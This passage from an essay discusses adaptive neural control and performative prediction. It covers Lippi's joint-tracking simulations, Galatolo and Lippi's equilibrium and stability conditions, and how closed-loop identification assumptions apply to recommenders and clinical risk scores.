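Without control, the joint moves away from zero. A conventional controller first made it follow a wave of height 0.3 for 150 steps. At that height the cubic term is at most 0.004, well below the noise's standard deviation of 0.025, so the data contained almost no information about the cubic term. Lippi then trained a network with eight hidden units on this data and deployed it alongside the conventional controller on a much larger wave, where the cubic term matters. The table gives the mean squared difference between the joint's position and the wave.

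| Controller | Tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With the network frozen after training | 0.122 |
| With the network still learning, in limited steps | 0.004 |
| With the network learning too slowly | 0.710 |
| With the network learning fast, in unlimited steps | 19.3 |

The figure for the frozen network is too favourable. It diverged in 64 of 100 runs, and the averages cover only the other 36.

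The simulation shows that a frozen network can be dangerous outside the range of its training data. It is weaker evidence for the action error as Lippi defines it, because the task changed at the same time as the controller. The larger wave would have taken the joint into unfamiliar states whatever the network did, so the shift was partly exogenous in Lee and Zrnic's terms. Deploying the network on the original small wave would have isolated the endogenous part.

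The same objection applies to another test, in which Lippi used an identification method designed to remove the first error. Once frozen and deployed, the resulting model had a tracking error of 0.212, slightly worse than the conventional controller alone. Unbiased identification therefore did not prevent the failure, but it also could not have supplied the information about the cubic term that the small wave had left out.

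Lippi also tried model reference adaptive control, a classical method that adjusts a controller until the plant behaves like a chosen model. Its error was 0.006, close to the best network's 0.004. Lippi attributes the gap to the method's formulas, which are linear in their adjustable parameters and, in Lippi's view, too rigid for the cubic term. But θx³ is linear in the parameter θ, so an engineer who suspected a cubic term could have included one.

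### When the controller and its data settle together

Galatolo and Lippi (2026), in *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*, include exactly such a term. They ask when a controller that never stops learning comes to rest. Two conditions must hold at the same time:

1. While this controller runs, the distribution of the plant's states stays the same from one step to the next.
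2. The gradient of the loss, averaged over that distribution, is zero, so the learning rule leaves the controller unchanged.

Training on old data can satisfy the second condition for the old distribution but violate the first, because the new controller changes the distribution. Galatolo and Lippi call this mismatch the action error.

Galatolo and Lippi link their work to performative prediction, citing the 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues for the idea of a stable model. If the loss is convex, a controller that meets both conditions is stable in this sense. For other losses the conditions are weaker, since a zero gradient may mark only a local optimum. The 2020 theorem assumes a limit on how far the data can shift when the model changes, whereas Galatolo and Lippi calculate the shift from the plant's equations.

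Their proof that an equilibrium exists extends the 1954 argument. With one adjustable parameter, an equilibrium exists if the average gradient is continuous over some range, negative at the lower end and positive at the upper end. For many parameters, they use a generalisation called the Brouwer degree. In their example, a penalty on large parameters guarantees the right signs at the edges, but it also moves the equilibrium slightly.

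Uniqueness is harder to guarantee because their general condition requires a penalty strong enough to outweigh every possible effect of the shifting data. At the noise level of their main simulation, the penalty weight would have to exceed 10^150. They acknowledge that the condition can be very conservative, and they instead checked stability near the equilibrium numerically.

Near an equilibrium, the question is how the average gradient changes when the controller changes slightly. Galatolo and Lippi split the answer into two parts:

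total slope = slope with the data held fixed + slope due to the shifting data

Slow learning converges if the total slope is positive. With several parameters, the slopes become matrices, and every eigenvalue of their sum must have a positive real part. In the running example, the gradient of half the squared error is p − (s + b p). Its slope is 1 with the data held fixed, and the shifting data contribute −b, so learning converges when b is below 1. Marcet and Sargent's condition for people who learn by regression gives the same limit.

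In a simulation, Galatolo and Lippi gave the controller a constant, a linear and a quadratic term but no cubic one, so it could not cancel the plant's cubic term exactly. The slope for the linear coefficient was 0.150 with the data held fixed and 0.365 with the shift included. An engineer who ignored the shift would expect an error in this coefficient to halve in about 92 steps, but it halved in about 38.

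The shift speeds up learning here because it counteracts the error. If the linear coefficient is too large, the plant returns to zero faster and its states stay closer together. The cubic term matters less in these states, so fitting the resulting data gives a smaller coefficient.

The data shift that speeds up slow learning would make full retraining unstable in the same plant and at the same equilibrium. If the engineer repeatedly waited for the states to settle and then refitted the coefficient completely, each round would multiply the error by −0.215 / 0.150, or about −1.4. The coefficient would overshoot further every time, as in the running example with b = −1.5.

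Galatolo and Lippi used a separate simulation to look for the cause of a failed deployment. They trained a network-like compensator while a strong conventional controller was running, then froze the compensator. When they weakened the conventional controller, the plant's states split into two clusters near −1.4 and 1.4. Raising the noise alone did not cause this split. Training with the weaker controller from the start avoided the split and brought the action error to zero. However, this compensator learned a cubic coefficient of 0.003 instead of the correct 0.15, because the plant had stayed too close to zero for training to recover the correct value. An action error of zero therefore shows only that the data did not shift, and the model may still be poor.

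The theory averages over the entire distribution of states at every step. Galatolo and Lippi say that learning from finite samples, following a changing target and enforcing safety limits all require further work.

### The classical assumptions outside the laboratory

The simulated joint has one state, a fixed equation and a recorded input. Much of classical identification relies on similar conditions, although no single method needs all of them. The table compares these conditions with those of a video recommender and a clinical score such as the one for pre-eclampsia.

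| Classical assumption | Recommender | Clinical risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Few inputs and outputs | fails for individual items, holds for a single setting | mostly holds |
| Fixed dynamics | fails over months | holds for the illness, less so for medical practice |
| Measured inputs | holds for what the platform shows | often fails, because treatment may go unrecorded |
| Known controller | holds for the company, fails for outsiders | holds for the score, fails for the doctor |
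| Freedom to add signals | holds for small, brief changes | mostly fails |
| Agreed objective | fails | mostly holds |

The first row matters most for recommenders. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, a common type of recommender describes each user and each item by 20 to 100 numbers. If recommendations acted on viewers through 100 separate inputs and the platform measured only watch time, Gustavsson and colleagues' rule for switching between linear controllers would require at least 101 controllers. The same rule requires two for a risk score with one input and one outcome.

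A platform can partly make up for this by trying many settings on different users at the same time, whereas an engineer usually has one furnace and must try settings one after another. But the platform's tests are not independent, because users talk to one another, and a creator who leaves because of one group's recommendations is gone for every group. De Pasquale and colleagues stress that friends can reinforce one another's opinions even when the platform shows each of them varied content.

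The main difficulty with a clinical score is that it affects the patient through a doctor, so the input to the patient is the aspirin rather than the score. The direct method can handle an unknown and changing controller, but it needs a record of that input. Researchers can instead treat the doctor and patient together as the plant, with the score as its input. The resulting estimate holds only while doctors trust the score to the same degree, just as b in the running example holds only for one ranking rule.

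Researchers also have less freedom than engineers to add test signals. An engineer can reduce a furnace's fuel for an hour to see what happens, but nobody should tell a doctor that a high-risk patient is safe just to see the effect. Researchers can still use a holdout set, because it withholds information without giving any that is false.

The choice of objective is the one assumption that more data cannot correct. Doctors and patients broadly agree that fewer cases of pre-eclampsia would be better, even if they disagree about who should bear the risk of an experiment. But a platform's viewers, creators and owners want different things, and in the three-creator example, whether Creator 2 should stay depends on whose objective is used.

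### Causal inference and the charge of rediscovery

A statistician could reply that much of this needs no control theory. Randomised trials, instrumental variables and reweighting already identify the effect of a deployed model, and since the 1980s epidemiologists have had methods for treatments that depend on how a patient responded to earlier ones. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues drew the link to causal inference in 2020, noting that readers familiar with the field can think of D(θ) as the distribution that results from an intervention setting the model to θ.

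A platform can measure a single effect by experiment, finding for example that b = 1.5, without any theory of feedback. But it needs to analyse the dynamics of the loop to conclude that retraining will then diverge, that averaging old data will not help, and that a penalty might. Control theory also explains when the plant can be identified from the loop's own movements, without an experiment, and how feedback affects the precision of the estimate.

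Neither field's basic methods allow for people who study the system and respond to it deliberately. Creators, for example, move towards formats that earn engagement, and some people use click farms to fake it. An engineer might mistake a burst of fake clicks for a useful outside signal, but it would be an invalid instrument if the people behind it chose videos that they expected to become popular anyway.

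Control engineers want a controller to have a strong effect on the plant. Researchers who study performative power measure the same kind of effect in platforms, but they do so because a company might abuse it.

Some critics may still suspect that machine learning has rediscovered old results under new names. The clearest case is Cheng and colleagues' work on the steerability of consumption. Its results for linear systems overlap with the identifiability conditions that control engineers published in the 1970s.

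The charge is weaker for convergence, because the 2020 theorem on retraining covers general losses and data distributions without assuming a linear plant. Marcet and Sargent did have a similar stability condition in 1989, and control researchers in the 1990s knew that repeated redesign could settle on a controller other than the best one. The 2020 paper cites related work on performativity in the social sciences, drifting data, people who adapt to a classifier, and causal inference. A year later, Miller and colleagues drew a connection with control by comparing their method with certainty equivalence.

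Citations are also patchy in the other direction. Lippi cites the survey by Gustavsson and colleagues and the later one by Forssell and Ljung for the bias in closed-loop data. The paper compares its problem with model collapse and with reinforcement learning from recorded data, but does not mention performative prediction. Galatolo and Lippi cite five works on performative prediction and its extensions, but none of the closed-loop identification papers from the 1970s. Lippi had cited one of those papers shortly before, so its absence from the joint paper does not mean he was unaware of it. Gaps in the reference lists of machine learning papers are likewise not proof that the researchers were unaware of the missing work.
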